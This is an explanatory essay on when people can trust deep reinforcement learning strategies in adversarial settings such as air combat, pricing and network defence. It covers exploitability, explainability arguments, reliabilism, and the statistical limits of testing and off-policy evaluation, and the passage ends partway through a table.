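# Trust in deep reinforcement learning systems in real-world strategic settings

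## Deep reinforcement learning and strategic settings

Deep reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer system learns how to act by trial and error and stores what it has learned in an artificial neural network. The designers specify a goal as a numerical score, and the system learns how to reach it through training. Such systems have beaten the best human players at Go and chess, and engineers have since tried the method in settings where the opponent is a pilot, a rival firm or an intruder in a computer network. It is harder to determine whether anyone should rely on a system in these settings than whether it wins games. *Domain-Level Explainability* (Andrulis, Meyer and colleagues, 2020), a short position paper, sets out this difficulty.

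### The learning loop

At each step the system receives an observation (a board position, a radar picture, a competitor's latest price), takes an action, and then receives a new observation and a reward, a number that records how well things went. In Go the reward is usually zero on every move until the end, when a win brings +1 and a loss −1. The policy is the learned rule that maps observations to actions. Many policies are random by design. They give each available action a probability, and the system draws an action according to those probabilities.

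Training aims at the policy with the highest expected discounted return. The return is the sum of all rewards from now on, with each one shrunk by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, for every step of delay:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

"Expected" means averaged over the chance in the environment and in the policy itself. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length overview, gives an example with a discount factor of γ = 0.99. A reward of 1 counts for 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17, so the quicker route scores slightly better. The discount factor also sets how far ahead the system effectively plans. At ten decisions a second, γ = 0.95 corresponds to a horizon of about two seconds, and a reward ten seconds away counts for less than one per cent of its undiscounted value. Someone has to choose the discount factor, and a policy that scores very well under that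 choice can still be short-sighted by any other standard.

Because rewards often come late, most methods also learn a value estimate, a prediction of the return from a given situation if the system keeps following its current policy. The return now equals the next reward plus γ times the return from the next step, so the system can correct its estimate after every step without waiting for the outcome. Suppose the estimate for the current position is 0.50, the system acts, no reward arrives, and the estimate for the new position is 0.60. With γ = 0.99, the action has turned out better than expected by 0.99 × 0.60 − 0.50 = 0.094. Actor-critic methods, a common family, use that difference to raise the value estimate for the old position and to make the action a little more probable in similar positions. After millions of these updates, the policy favours actions that tended to precede high reward,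 but nobody has written down a reason for any of them.

For a small problem, the policy could be a table with one row per situation, and an auditor could read it. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) explains that tables fail for realistic problems because there are too many situations to list. New situations tend to resemble old ones, though, and a neural network can carry a response over from one to the other. The network is a long chain of sums, multiplications and simple thresholds, with coefficients (often millions of them) that training adjusts. Engineers can inspect every coefficient, but no single one need correspond to a plan, a threat or a rule of thumb, and each may affect the response to a vast range of situations. An engineer can run the network to find out what the policy does in any one situation, but nobody can read off what it does in general,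 or why. Relying on resemblance can also cause errors, since a situation that looks familiar but differs in one decisive detail may get the familiar response.

### Self-play and tree search

A system that learns a game by trial and error needs an opponent, preferably one that improves at the same pace. In self-play, the system trains against copies or past versions of itself. DeepMind's co-founder Hassabis (2026) recounts in *From games to biology and beyond* that the company's Go program, AlphaGo, first learned from the games of human experts and then played hundreds of thousands of games against itself. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started from random play and used no human games.

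Self-play is difficult because each copy of the system treats the other as part of its environment, which changes whenever the other copy learns. Murphy warns that a system training only against its current self can overfit to its own way of playing, which is why designers often save older versions to use as opponents. Idealised forms of self-play provably converge to a policy that no opponent can exploit, but real training runs are not guaranteed to do so. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) found that the self-taught Go program KataGo was highly exploitable.

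AlphaGo searches ahead before each move instead of simply playing its network's first suggestion. Google DeepMind describes a policy network that selects moves and a value network that predicts the winner, which the program combines using Monte Carlo tree search. The search makes many passes through the tree of possible continuations, each starting from the current position. It prefers moves that have scored well so far and moves that the policy network rates highly but that it has seldom tried. When it reaches a new position, it can use the value network's estimate instead of playing the game out, and it averages that estimate into the scores of the moves that led there. The policy network thus limits the breadth of the search, and the value network limits its depth. In the later program AlphaZero, the search results also serve as training targets. The network learns to predict the moves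 that the search preferred, so the next search starts from better guesses. An engineer can print the tree to see the lines of play and the numbers attached to them, but many of those numbers come from the network.

### When the other side chooses

In a strategic setting, the result depends on other parties who choose their own actions and can adapt. Much of control engineering deals instead with passive machines. A furnace is subject to noise, wear and changing weather, but it does not change its behaviour to defeat the controller. If engineers run the controller 10,000 times under realistic conditions and it fails twice, they can estimate how often it will fail in the next 10,000 runs. But an opponent who discovers the conditions that led to those two failures may be able to recreate them on purpose, and the measured rate would then no longer predict how often the controller fails.

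Opponents also hide information. Go is a game of perfect information, in which both players see the whole board, but in Texas hold'em poker each player's cards are private. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) uses Texas hold'em as its example of a game that calls for probabilistic reasoning and bluffing. Predictability is a weakness in poker because a player who bets only on strong hands reveals their strength by betting.

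The use of learned policies varies widely across fields like these. They have flown real fighter aircraft in air combat tests, but in network defence, researchers mostly train and test them on simulated networks. Their use in pricing and trading is harder to establish, because firms automate both heavily and seldom disclose what method produced a given price or order. Economists suspect that some sellers' pricing software uses learned policies. The strategic problems are much older than deep reinforcement learning, and analysts have used game-theoretic models in conflict research, pricing and logistics for decades, though they had to simplify the problems a good deal to solve them.

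### Best response, equilibrium and exploitability

Game theory has a measure of how badly an opponent could hurt a policy. It applies most cleanly to two-player zero-sum games, in which one side's gain is the other side's loss. A best response is a policy that does as well as possible against one fixed opponent. Two policies are in equilibrium when each is a best response to the other, so neither player can gain by changing policy alone. All equilibria of a two-player zero-sum game give the same average payoff, called the value of the game, and a player who follows an equilibrium policy receives at least that much on average against any opponent.

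The exploitability of a policy π is what a best response gains beyond that value:

exploitability(π) = u(BR(π), π) − v*

Here u(BR(π), π) is the best responder's average payoff against π, and v* is the value of the game for the best responder's seat. Wang and colleagues define exploitability this way. Murphy and Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, average over the two seats, which gives the same result when the game is symmetric and the same policy plays both.

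Rock-paper-scissors can be scored as +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. In equilibrium, both players choose each sign a third of the time, and the value of the game is 0. A player who chooses rock 40% of the time, paper 30% and scissors 30% departs from this equilibrium.

| Opponent | Opponent's average gain per game |
|---|---|
| Always rock | 0.3 − 0.3 = 0 |
| Always paper | 0.4 − 0.3 = +0.1 |
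| Always scissors | 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1 |
| Each sign a third of the time | 0 |
| A copy of the player | 0 |

The best response to this player is to play paper every time, which wins an average of 0.1 points per game (the player's exploitability), or about 100 points over 1,000 games. The player breaks even on average against a random opponent and against a copy of itself, so an evaluator who tried only those two opponents would find nothing wrong, however long the trial ran. A policy that beats a flawed player may also do badly against others. Always playing paper, for example, loses every game once an opponent notices and switches to scissors.

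The moves in rock-paper-scissors can't be ranked from weakest to strongest, because paper beats rock, scissors beat paper and rock beats scissors. Game theorists call this circular pattern non-transitive. In self-play, a system that learns only to beat its latest version may move from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock, beating its previous version each time without improving overall.

A duel between two aircraft is roughly zero-sum, but pricing is not, because two sellers can both gain at their customers' expense. In games that are not zero-sum, playing an equilibrium strategy protects a player much less. One of Murphy's examples is Chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other. If one stays on course and the other swerves, they score 7 and 2 respectively. If both swerve, they score 6 each, and if both stay, they crash and score 0. The game has two equilibria in which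 one driver stays and the other swerves. If each driver follows the equilibrium that favours him, both stay on course and crash. An equilibrium policy in this game is therefore safe only if the other party follows the matching one.

Even in zero-sum games, calculating exploitability exactly soon becomes impossible because it requires searching the entire game tree. Timbers and colleagues call it barely feasible for one restricted form of two-player poker, which has about 10¹⁴ decision points. No-limit poker has around 10¹⁶⁰ and Go about 10¹⁷⁰. They instead hold the policy fixed, which turns the opponent's task into an ordinary single-player learning problem, and train a second system to beat it. This attacker's average winnings are a lower bound on the policy's true exploitability. Low winnings prove much less than high ones, because a better attacker might have won more.

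They also showed how far match results can mislead. They trained a network for 100,000 games with a standard actor-critic method in Leduc poker, a version of poker small enough for exact calculation. The network lost 0.72 a game against a program built to approach equilibrium play. A best response would have won about 2.39 a game against it, slightly more than a best response would win against a player who acts at random. The training method is not known for producing safe play in games with hidden cards, so the result may not apply to stronger systems, but the 2.39 could not have been predicted from the 0.72.

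Exploitability is a coarse measure. A strong chess program with a single losing line is as exploitable as a program that always resigns, because a best response beats both every time. Timbers and colleagues therefore propose also measuring how much training the attacker needed.

### Move 37

When nobody can calculate the worst case, a natural check is to have an expert review what the policy does. In March 2016 AlphaGo played a five-game match in Seoul against Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players in the world. Its move 37 in the second game was so unusual that the professional commentators at first thought it was a mistake. According to Hassabis, about a hundred moves later the stone was in exactly the right place for AlphaGo to win. A Go player quoted by Google Arts & Culture said no experienced human would have played the move, and AlphaGo calculated the chance of a human choosing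 it as one in ten thousand.

The commentators judged AlphaGo's move by the accumulated teaching of Go, which misled them in this case. Trusting the program whenever it did something strange would have been no safer, because AlphaGo lost the fourth game of the match. Spectators could not tell from the move alone whether it was an insight or a blunder, but they could find out by watching the rest of the game, and a wrong guess did them no harm. An air force or a bank has to decide whether to act on a system's recommended move before it knows the outcome.

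## What trust in a learned strategy requires

Trust is an attitude that can lead to reliance, which is a behaviour. A commander who acts on a system's recommendation relies on it even if she does not trust it, perhaps because she is following orders or has no time to work out anything better. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on how people work with automated machinery, defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person achieve her goals when the outcome is uncertain and she is vulnerable. It separates trust from reliance because other factors also affect whether people rely on automation. An operator may trust the automation and still leave it off because she has no time to engage it or because engaging it takes more effort than it saves.

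People can rely on automation too much or too little. When the automated navigation of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew did not step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Lee and See call this misuse. They call the opposite error disuse, as when operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

### Trustworthiness, warrant and calibration

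Trustworthiness, unlike trust, is a property of the system. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2020) ties it to a contract, a stated behavior that the user expects from the system. A system is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it is capable of fulfilling it. A user trusts the system if she believes it has that capability and accepts the risk that she is wrong. Jacovi and colleagues insist that the contract be explicit, which for a learned strategy means specifying the opponent. "Wins nine games in ten against the opponents it has met" is one contract, and "does not lose repeatedly to an opponent who has studied it" is another. The Go program KataGo plays at a superhuman level but proved highly exploitable, so it can fulfill the first contract and still fail the second.

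Trust is warranted when the system's trustworthiness causes it. Jacovi and colleagues propose testing this by measuring a user's trust before and after making the system worse or better. If she trusts a program because of its polished display, her trust will not fall when its predictions get worse, so it was unwarranted even while the predictions were good.

Trust is calibrated when its degree matches the system's actual capability. Lee and See add two further criteria, resolution and functional specificity. Trust has good resolution if it changes noticeably when capability does. An operator's trust that barely changes when a system's success rate drops from 95% to 60% has poor resolution. Trust has good functional specificity if it attaches to particular functions. For example, a pilot might trust a system to evade a missile but not to decide when to break off a fight. Trust can also be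 calibrated by accident, as when a polished display happens to inspire the right amount of confidence. The user discovers the accident only when the system gets worse while the display stays the same.

According to Jacovi and colleagues, warranted trust can come from a system's reasoning or from its behaviour. Trust is intrinsic when the user understands how the system reached its decision and that reasoning fits her prior idea of good reasoning. Extrinsic trust is based on behaviour and amounts to trust in whatever evaluation the system has passed. They compare the system to a doctor, whom a patient may trust because she cites respectable studies or because she has a long record of correct diagnoses.

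### The argument for transparency

Andrulis and colleagues, three of them at the German AI company Aleph Alpha and two at the University of Duisburg-Essen, argue that a superhuman strategy has to earn trust through its reasoning. Their argument can be set out in four steps:

1. An expert who delegates a strategic decision cannot fully verify the system's suggestion, so she has to trust the system. Trust rests on reliability and transparency.
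2. In complex real-world settings, testers often cannot validate a strategy's robustness empirically.
3. Transparency must therefore carry the trust.
4. Present explanation methods do not make a strategy transparent to an expert in the field, so researchers need to develop methods that do.

The first step draws on a review of empirical research, which found that four things build trust in AI: transparency, reliability, tangibility (roughly, whether the user can perceive the system as a physical thing) and task characteristics. Andrulis and colleagues keep transparency and reliability because these do not depend on the particular system. But that research examined what makes people trust AI, and a polished display can also make people trust it, so a separate argument is needed to show whether transparency and reliability *warrant* trust.

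They also equate reliability with robustness, but a system can be reliable in ordinary use and fail as soon as conditions change. Robustness is always relative to some kind of change. Hornischer (2026), in *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI*, adopts a definition of robustness as the relative stability of one thing, such as a system's performance in use, under specific changes to another, such as the mix of cases it encounters. A tester may be able to validate a strategy's robustness to sensor noise but not to a new opponent.

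The position paper supports the second step with reasoning but no experiments. It cites findings that deep reinforcement learning systems generalise badly, that crude attacks can hurt them, and that changing the random seed (the number that initialises the randomness in training) can produce drastically different results. These findings came from tests, so they show that many learned policies are fragile, but not that testing cannot reveal the fragility. The argument for that stronger claim rests on the complexity of strategic settings, which Andrulis and colleagues break down into seven sources.

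| | Source of complexity | Illustration from air combat |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | Spatial and temporal reasoning: the right action depends on past and future states as well as the visible one | A turn that looks safe now leaves the aircraft slow a minute later |
| C2 | Collaboration: the actions of partners and competitors depend on one another | An attack makes sense only if the wingman is in position |
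| C3 | Decisions under uncertainty: information is incomplete or doubtful | Radar shows an aircraft but not what it is carrying |
| C4 | Resource management: short-term resources serve a long-term goal, and a good move may look bad for a while | A pilot burns fuel early to gain height |
| C5 | Opponent modelling and learning: players adapt to each other | The opponent stops falling for a feint |
| C6 | Adversarial real-time planning: plans must reach far ahead because rewards are rare | The score changes only when somebody is hit |
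| C7 | Huge action and state spaces: there are far more variables and options than in classical strategy games | Every aircraft has its own speed, height, heading, sensors and weapons |

Andrulis and colleagues hold that OpenAI Five, a system that competed successfully with the world's best players of the team video game DOTA 2, mastered all seven. They count up to 80,000 turns in a match, with as many as 170,000 possible actions at each. They infer that we should expect superhuman strategies outside games as well. But OpenAI Five could train in the same game it would play, under the same rules, and restart it any number of times. An air force cannot train a system under those conditions. None of the seven sources covers the simulator gap, the difference between the training world and the real one, which is a large part of why a test result may not carry over.

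### What a strategic explanation would contain

Many explanation methods highlight the parts of an input that most affected an output, or approximate a network with a simpler model such as a decision tree. Andrulis and colleagues doubt that a superhuman strategy would survive the simplification. They want explanations at the domain level, in terms that an expert who knows no machine learning can use, and they borrow the content from scenario planning, in which organisations work through several possible futures instead of betting on one forecast. An explanation should supply:

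- future projections (E1): what the system expects to happen next, including what competitors may do;
- hypothetical scenarios (E2): how the recommendation or its result would change if the situation were different;
- risk (E3): what could go wrong through chance or through the uncertain behaviour of partners and competitors;
- uncertainty (E4): how well the system's model is likely to fit the present situation, with a warning when the case is unlike those it trained on.

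Suppose a system advises a pilot to turn away from an opponent she would have chased. A saliency map might show that the advice depended on the opponent's altitude. A domain-level explanation would show that the system predicts the opponent will dive within ten seconds, and that it would advise a chase if she had more fuel. The explanation would also show that the turn fails about one time in eight and that the system has rarely trained against this type of aircraft.

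She could argue with an explanation like that, but its parts need different kinds of support. The expected dive and the effect of extra fuel describe the system's predictions and preferences, so engineers can check them by examining the system itself. The figure of one in eight is a claim about the world, and it is useful only if turns of this kind go wrong about that often. The warning about unfamiliar aircraft is likewise useful only if such warnings tend to precede errors. Checking either one requires counting actual errors. To meet E3 and E4, the designers therefore need much of the empirical evidence that, as explained in step 2, is often unobtainable.

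Andrulis and colleagues also sketch a "trusted zone" in terms of robustness and explainability. In their diagram, a system with both properties earns the most trust, and a system with only one may earn some. On this view, an opaque system can be trusted if there is reason to think it robust. It is harder to see why an explainable system that is not robust should earn trust in an adversarial setting, unless the user can tell from the explanation when to ignore the system.

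### The case for a track record

Philosophers of science have faced a similar problem with computer simulations. A climate model or a simulated collision involves more steps than any human could check, so its process is opaque to the people who use its results. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, accept that this opacity is unavoidable but deny that it rules out knowledge. Their position, computational reliabilism, adapts the philosopher Alvin Goldman's idea that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. In Goldman's example, a good cup of espresso makes a good next cup more likely if it came from a reliable machine, but not if a bad machine got lucky, and the drinker does not need to understand the machine.

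Goldman's theory does not require anyone to know that the process is reliable. Durán and Formanek add that requirement, and list four sources of reasons:

- verification and validation, which check that the program correctly solves the mathematical model it implements and that its results match measurements;
- robustness analysis, in which researchers build many structurally different models and see whether they agree;
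- a history of successful and unsuccessful uses;
- expert knowledge, which is weak on its own because one expert's judgement can be idiosyncratic.

Engineers could gather similar evidence for a learned strategy without having to interpret the policy itself. They could compare simulated flights with real ones, train policies in simulators built on different assumptions to see whether the policies recommend the same manoeuvre, and record every failure in service.

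Reliabilism depends on similarity, however. A process that is reliable in one situation is likely to be reliable in a similar one, all else being equal. An opponent who adapts can search for dissimilar situations, where a policy's record is no evidence of its reliability. Citing other critics, Schmidt and Blatt (2026) acknowledge in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* that the possibility of adversarial attacks makes the four sources problematic, and that securing reliability may require a broader robustness analysis that never ends.

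Another objection, from the philosopher Paul Humphreys, is that some errors are too rare to change a system's success rate but too serious to ignore. If a face-recognition program with a near-perfect record placed one innocent person at a crime scene, he would no longer call it reliable. Durán (2025), in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*, replies by distinguishing random errors from systematic ones. If the error does not recur when engineers rerun the program under similar conditions, it may have been bad luck, and they can still call the program reliable. If the same error recurs, the program probably has a flaw, and Durán would then ask which reason for trusting it was inadequate, incorrect or missing. He describes the first Ariane 5 rocket, which broke up about 37 seconds after launch in 1996. Its guidance software had worked on Ariane 4, but the new rocket's horizontal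 velocity produced a number too large for the space the software allotted to it.

Durán's distinction matters even more when an opponent is looking for errors to exploit. The opponent may be able to trigger a recurring failure at will, but can do little with one that never repeats. Trying to reproduce a failure therefore also shows whether an opponent could use it, which is a good reason to investigate individual failures instead of reporting only average performance.

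Schmidt and Blatt mostly accept computational reliabilism but want to amend it. They note that a person's belief depends on how she reads the output as well as on the program. A screen that labels an object "door, 100%" may convince a novice that no doubt is possible, while a developer who knows the software stays cautious. The same output can therefore be part of a reliable belief-forming process for the developer but not for the novice. They also argue that the required success rate rises with the moral stakes, and that most users will have to depend on independent certifiers. Certifiers need a "construction model" of the system, which lists its main elements, the crucial design choices, the problems the developers foresee and what they have done about them. Without some knowledge of the inner workings, a certifier would not know what kinds of error to look for. Some transparency therefore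 helps in assessing reliability, though it falls well short of a full explanation of each decision.

### Whether an explanation can replace missing evidence

The third step in Andrulis and colleagues' argument does not follow from the first two. If testing cannot establish that a strategy is robust, something else might. If nothing can, the right response is to delegate less or to put hard limits on what the system can do. Andrulis and colleagues themselves mention built-in safety constraints as one answer to poor robustness.

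A policy can also be fully understood and still lose. A rock-paper-scissors player who favours rock has a simple strategy, but loses in the long run to anyone who always plays paper. In so small a game, understanding the policy is enough to determine how robust it is, because a few sums give the best response and its winnings. For a policy that controls an aircraft or defends a computer network, an explanation leaves out most of what the neural network computes, and no comparable calculation is available. The explanation may show that the policy responds only weakly to threats from below, in which case testers would know to attack from there. A successful attack would prove a weakness, while a failed one would rule out only that line of attack.

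The opponent may also read an explanation of a learned strategy. In a two-player zero-sum game, a player with an equilibrium policy can publish it without losing anything. Any other policy has a best response that exploits it, and a clear explanation makes that response easier to find. Designers who rely on transparency for trust therefore have to decide who sees the explanation.

In a related philosophical debate about AI in science, Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, quotes Inkeri Koskinen's claim that analyses of how an AI system reached a result "do not provide justificatory reasons", because they don't give researchers everything they need to judge whether the result is valid. Peters replies that an opaque model with an added explanation system may in principle provide such reasons, since explanation systems can already show which features mattered most, describe the model's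 training and indicate its accuracy. His reply is partly persuasive, but a model's accuracy is evidence of its reliability regardless of which program displays it.

An explanation can show users when to rely on a system, which an overall success rate can't. Jacovi and colleagues demonstrate this with a model that performs no better than chance. Suppose a system gives 100 recommendations and 50 are right. A user who knows only this has no reason to follow them. Now suppose an explanation reveals that the system does well in daylight and badly in darkness, with 45 of 50 recommendations right by day and 5 of 50 by night. The system hasn't improved, but she can now justifiably follow it by day and ignore it by night. An opponent who learns of the pattern will attack at night. A user who follows the system without knowing the pattern will then be wrong nine times in ten, while one who knows it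 loses only the system's help. This is the strongest reason for wanting explanations in a strategic setting, but it depends on someone having measured the system's accuracy separately for day and night.

### Why expert judgement is a weak check

Intrinsic trust requires the system's reasoning to match what the user already regards as good reasoning, but a superhuman strategy is valuable where it departs from that reasoning. Andrulis and colleagues recognise this problem and criticise the idea that an explanation succeeds when it lets a user predict the system's behaviour, because this assumes that she can easily judge the right action herself. Citing the psychologist Robin Hogarth, they argue that people should not trust intuitive judgement in highly complex and uncertain domains.

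Intuition comes from practice with feedback, so it is only as good as the feedback. A chess player makes thousands of decisions and soon learns how most of them turned out, but a general may fight only one war in a career. A network defender who sees no intrusions for a year cannot tell whether the defences worked, nobody attacked or the intruders went unnoticed. Feedback can also mislead an expert who judges a move by its early results, because a good move may look bad for a while, as Andrulis and colleagues say of resource management. An expert who overrules a recommendation usually doesn't find out what would have happened had she followed it, so she can grow more confident in overruling without her judgment being tested.

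Go players get plentiful and reliable feedback, but it came from games between humans, and it did not help the professional commentators judge AlphaGo's move 37. A good explanation could have helped by showing them the position the program predicted many moves later, because a strong player who could not judge the move itself could still say who was ahead in that position. She would then be relying on the program's prediction of the moves in between, which would have to be judged by the program's record.

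### What a person who delegates needs to know

Whether the evidence comes from tests or from explanations, someone who hands a decision to a learned policy needs answers to five questions.

- How often does it fail? The answer should include the number of trials and the conditions, because small numbers flatter. A system that fails one time in ten still has about a 12% chance of getting through 20 trials without a failure. How low the rate must be depends on the stakes.
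- When does it fail? She needs to know which conditions bring failures on, whether the failures recur when engineers recreate those conditions, and whether she will get a warning in time to take over.
- How badly does it fail? Two systems with the same failure rate are not equally safe if one wastes fuel when it fails and the other loses the aircraft. She should know the worst outcome that anyone has seen, what limits the damage and whether it can be undone.
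- Against whom was it tested? A record against past versions of itself, or against opponents who had never seen it, says little about an enemy who has studied it. She should ask whether anyone has trained an opponent specifically to beat it, for how long and with how much access to the system.
- Who would notice? Somebody has to be watching, with enough independent information to recognise a failure and the authority to step in. The crew of the Royal Majesty could have taken over at any time in those 24 hours.

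## Mathematical arguments on the limits of testing

Andrulis and colleagues claim that testers often cannot validate a strategy's robustness in complex real settings, but they give no calculation to support this. Statisticians and software engineers have calculated how much testing can show, mostly for systems that face no opponent. Even for those systems, demonstrating a very low failure rate takes very many trials, and an opponent who adapts makes the problem harder.

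### The number of trials

Suppose a system has the same unknown chance p of failing on every trial, and no trial affects another. The chance that it gets through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. After n clean trials, a tester can rule out any value of p that would have made such a run very unlikely. If she sets the threshold at 5%, the largest value she cannot rule out is the solution of

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

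For large n, the solution is very close to p = 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this value the 95% upper bound on the failure rate.

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed, all without failure |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3 million |

One failure among the 30,000 trials raises the bound to about 1.6 in 10,000. The tester then needs about 47,000 trials in all, with no second failure, to bring the bound back to 1 in 10,000.

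*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the research organisation RAND, applied the same formula to self-driving cars. Road crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher than this, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, which would take a hundred cars 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. To have an 80% chance of showing that its cars are safer than human drivers, the fleet would need about 11 billion miles if they cause 20% fewer deaths per mile, and 215 billion if they cause 5% fewer.

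Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked how long a program is likely to keep running. For an observer with no prior opinion, they derived the probability that a program with t₀ hours of failure-free running will run for another t hours:

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running for another 1,000 without failing. Regulators of civil aircraft ask for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours from some equipment. An observer would have to watch a program run without failing for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, before it had an even chance of running for another billion.

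Fixing faults as they appear improves reliability less and less as testing continues. Littlewood and Strigini give test data from a command and control system whose engineers repaired it after each failure. Between the 40th and 130th failures, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up first, and the remaining faults take longer to find because they rarely cause failures.

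Wars and market crises offer very few trials. If a system comes through three crises without failing, its failure rate could still be as high as 63% by the exact formula. Ten thousand trades on one afternoon of a market crash are not 10,000 independent trials, because a policy that misjudges the crash may get most of them wrong for the same reason.

These limits matter less where a modest failure rate is good enough, since 299 failure-free trials are often feasible. Testers can also draw on evidence from outside the test, such as long experience with similar designs. Littlewood and Strigini's full formula allows for prior beliefs of this kind, but the beliefs have to be very strong to make up for a short test. In one of their examples, an engineer who wants even odds of a million hours without failure, but can test for only 1,000, essentially has to start out believing that the system will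 achieve this.

Actual use eventually supplies more trials than any test programme. Waymo reports that its robotaxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026, close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million. But in September 2025 a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, and a second car struck and killed the fallen rider, according to the Tucson.com news report *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*. If that death counts as a failure, and there were no others, the required distance rises to about 435 million miles. *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*, on the French technology site Clubic, reports that Waymo still has too few miles to give separate figures for fatal crashes.

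The record is already informative for more frequent events. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), the research institute of American car insurers, studied about 50 million miles driven by Waymo's cars and found a crash rate 68% below that of human drivers. Its researchers had to decide what counted as a crash, and in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* they estimate that only 22% of 736 crashes involving automated cars were serious enough that someone would probably have reported them to the police.

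### When an opponent chooses the test

Other road users seldom try to make a robotaxi crash, whereas an opponent in a strategic setting looks for ways to make the system fail. Consider a game-playing policy with a single flaw, a position from which it always loses. In ordinary play the position comes up once in a million games. The chance of meeting it at least once in 10,000 test games is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.01

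or about 1%. The test will almost certainly miss the flaw, and the tester will correctly conclude that it costs the policy fewer than 3 ordinary games in 10,000. An opponent who can steer the game into that position will nevertheless win every time.

How often an opponent can steer a game to a flaw in the policy depends on who makes the moves that lead there. Suppose the flaw appears only in a position that follows six unusual moves, each of which has a one-in-ten chance in ordinary play. If all six moves are the opponent's, she can play them on purpose and reach the position in every game. If three of them are the policy's, and it still makes each one only a tenth of the time, she can reach the position in one game in 1,000.

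In general, let k be the largest factor by which an opponent can raise the probability of any course of play above its probability in testing. Then

failure rate against the opponent ≤ k × failure rate in testing

In the example, k is a million if the opponent makes all six moves and 1,000 if she makes three. Average results limit the worst case only when k is small, and k can be very large in a long game with many options at each turn. When k is a million, the policy could still lose every game even if its test failure rate is proven to be 3 in 10,000.

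Littlewood and Strigini argue that failures in testing ordinary software predict failures in use only if the test cases are statistically representative of the inputs in use, and that engineers have no general way to convert a result from one environment to another. For example, the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another. A representative test of a learned strategy would have to include the moves that future opponents will choose after studying it, and testers have no sample of those moves.

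The opponent still has to find the flaw. If she played normally, she would need a million games on average to come across it, and the system's owner might notice her trying. Owners can slow a search by limiting how often outsiders play against the system and by not releasing copies. These measures help less if she can learn from partial successes where to look, or if she obtains a copy and practises in private.

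Testers can also search for flaws by training an opponent against the system before anyone relies on it, and researchers have found serious flaws in Go systems this way. A search that finds no flaw is weaker evidence, because it gives only a lower bound on how exploitable the system is. If an opponent finds a flaw first, an air force may permanently lose aircraft, whereas a firm can withdraw a pricing system after one bad day.

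### Judging a new policy from old records

Off-policy evaluation is the task of estimating a new policy's results from records of past decisions, such as a bank's trades or a navy's exercise logs. It is useful because live trials are scarce and risky, but it is difficult because the records show the results of the old policy.

The basic method, importance sampling, gives more weight to past episodes in which the recorded actions are ones the new policy would have been likely to take. Let b be the old policy and π the new one, and let b(a|s) be the probability that the old policy takes action a in situation s. The probability of a whole episode is a product with two factors for each step. One is the probability that the policy takes the recorded action, and the other is the probability that the world, including the other parties, responds with the recorded next situation. If the world responds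 to an action in the same way under both policies, the second factors cancel when the analyst divides the episode's probability under π by its probability under b. The result is the episode's weight:

w = [π(a₁|s₁) / b(a₁|s₁)] × … × [π(a_T|s_T) / b(a_T|s_T)]

where T is the number of steps. An episode that the new policy would produce twice as often as the old one counts double. The analyst multiplies each episode's return G by its weight and averages over all N episodes:

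estimated value of π = (w₁G₁ + … + w_N G_N) / N

This estimate is exactly right on average, because an episode's probability under b multiplied by its weight equals its probability under π. This requires the old policy to have sometimes taken every action that the new one might take. If a navy's ships always turned away from a certain threat, its logs contain no evidence about what happens when a ship turns towards it.

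The estimate is right on average but can vary wildly from one set of records to another. Suppose that the old policy chose between options A and B by tossing a fair coin at each step, and that the new policy chooses A 90% of the time and B 10%. Every A in a record multiplies its weight by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, and every B multiplies it by 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. The average of these two factors is 1, but the average of their squares, the second moment, is

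½ × 1.8² + ½ × 0.2² = 1.64

Because the coin tosses are independent, the second moment of the whole weight after T steps is 1.64ᵀ, and the weight's variance is 1.64ᵀ − 1. The second moment is about 141 after 10 steps, 20,000 after 20 and 5.5 × 10¹⁰ after 50. Even if every episode had a return of 1, the analyst would need about 5.5 trillion fifty-step episodes to get an estimate with a standard error of 0.1.

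With fewer episodes, the estimate is likely to be much too low. The new policy would choose A about 45 times in 50, but a fair coin produces 45 or more As in about two episodes per billion. A typical episode has 25 of each and a weight of about 8 × 10⁻¹², so it adds almost nothing to the total. If a million episodes all have a return of 1, the estimate should be 1 but will usually be below 0.25.

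The problem is much smaller when the new policy stays close to the old one. If the new policy chose A 60% of the time instead of 90%, the second moment would be 1.04 per step and about 7 after 50 steps. For larger changes, analysts can reduce the variance in several ways, but each has a drawback.

| Method | How it reduces the variance | What it requires or gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Weight each reward only by the choices made before it | Early rewards no longer depend on later choices | It helps little if the only reward is a win or loss at the end |
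| Divide by the sum of the weights, or cap large weights | A few episodes can no longer push the estimate to extreme values | The estimate is no longer right on average for a limited set of records |
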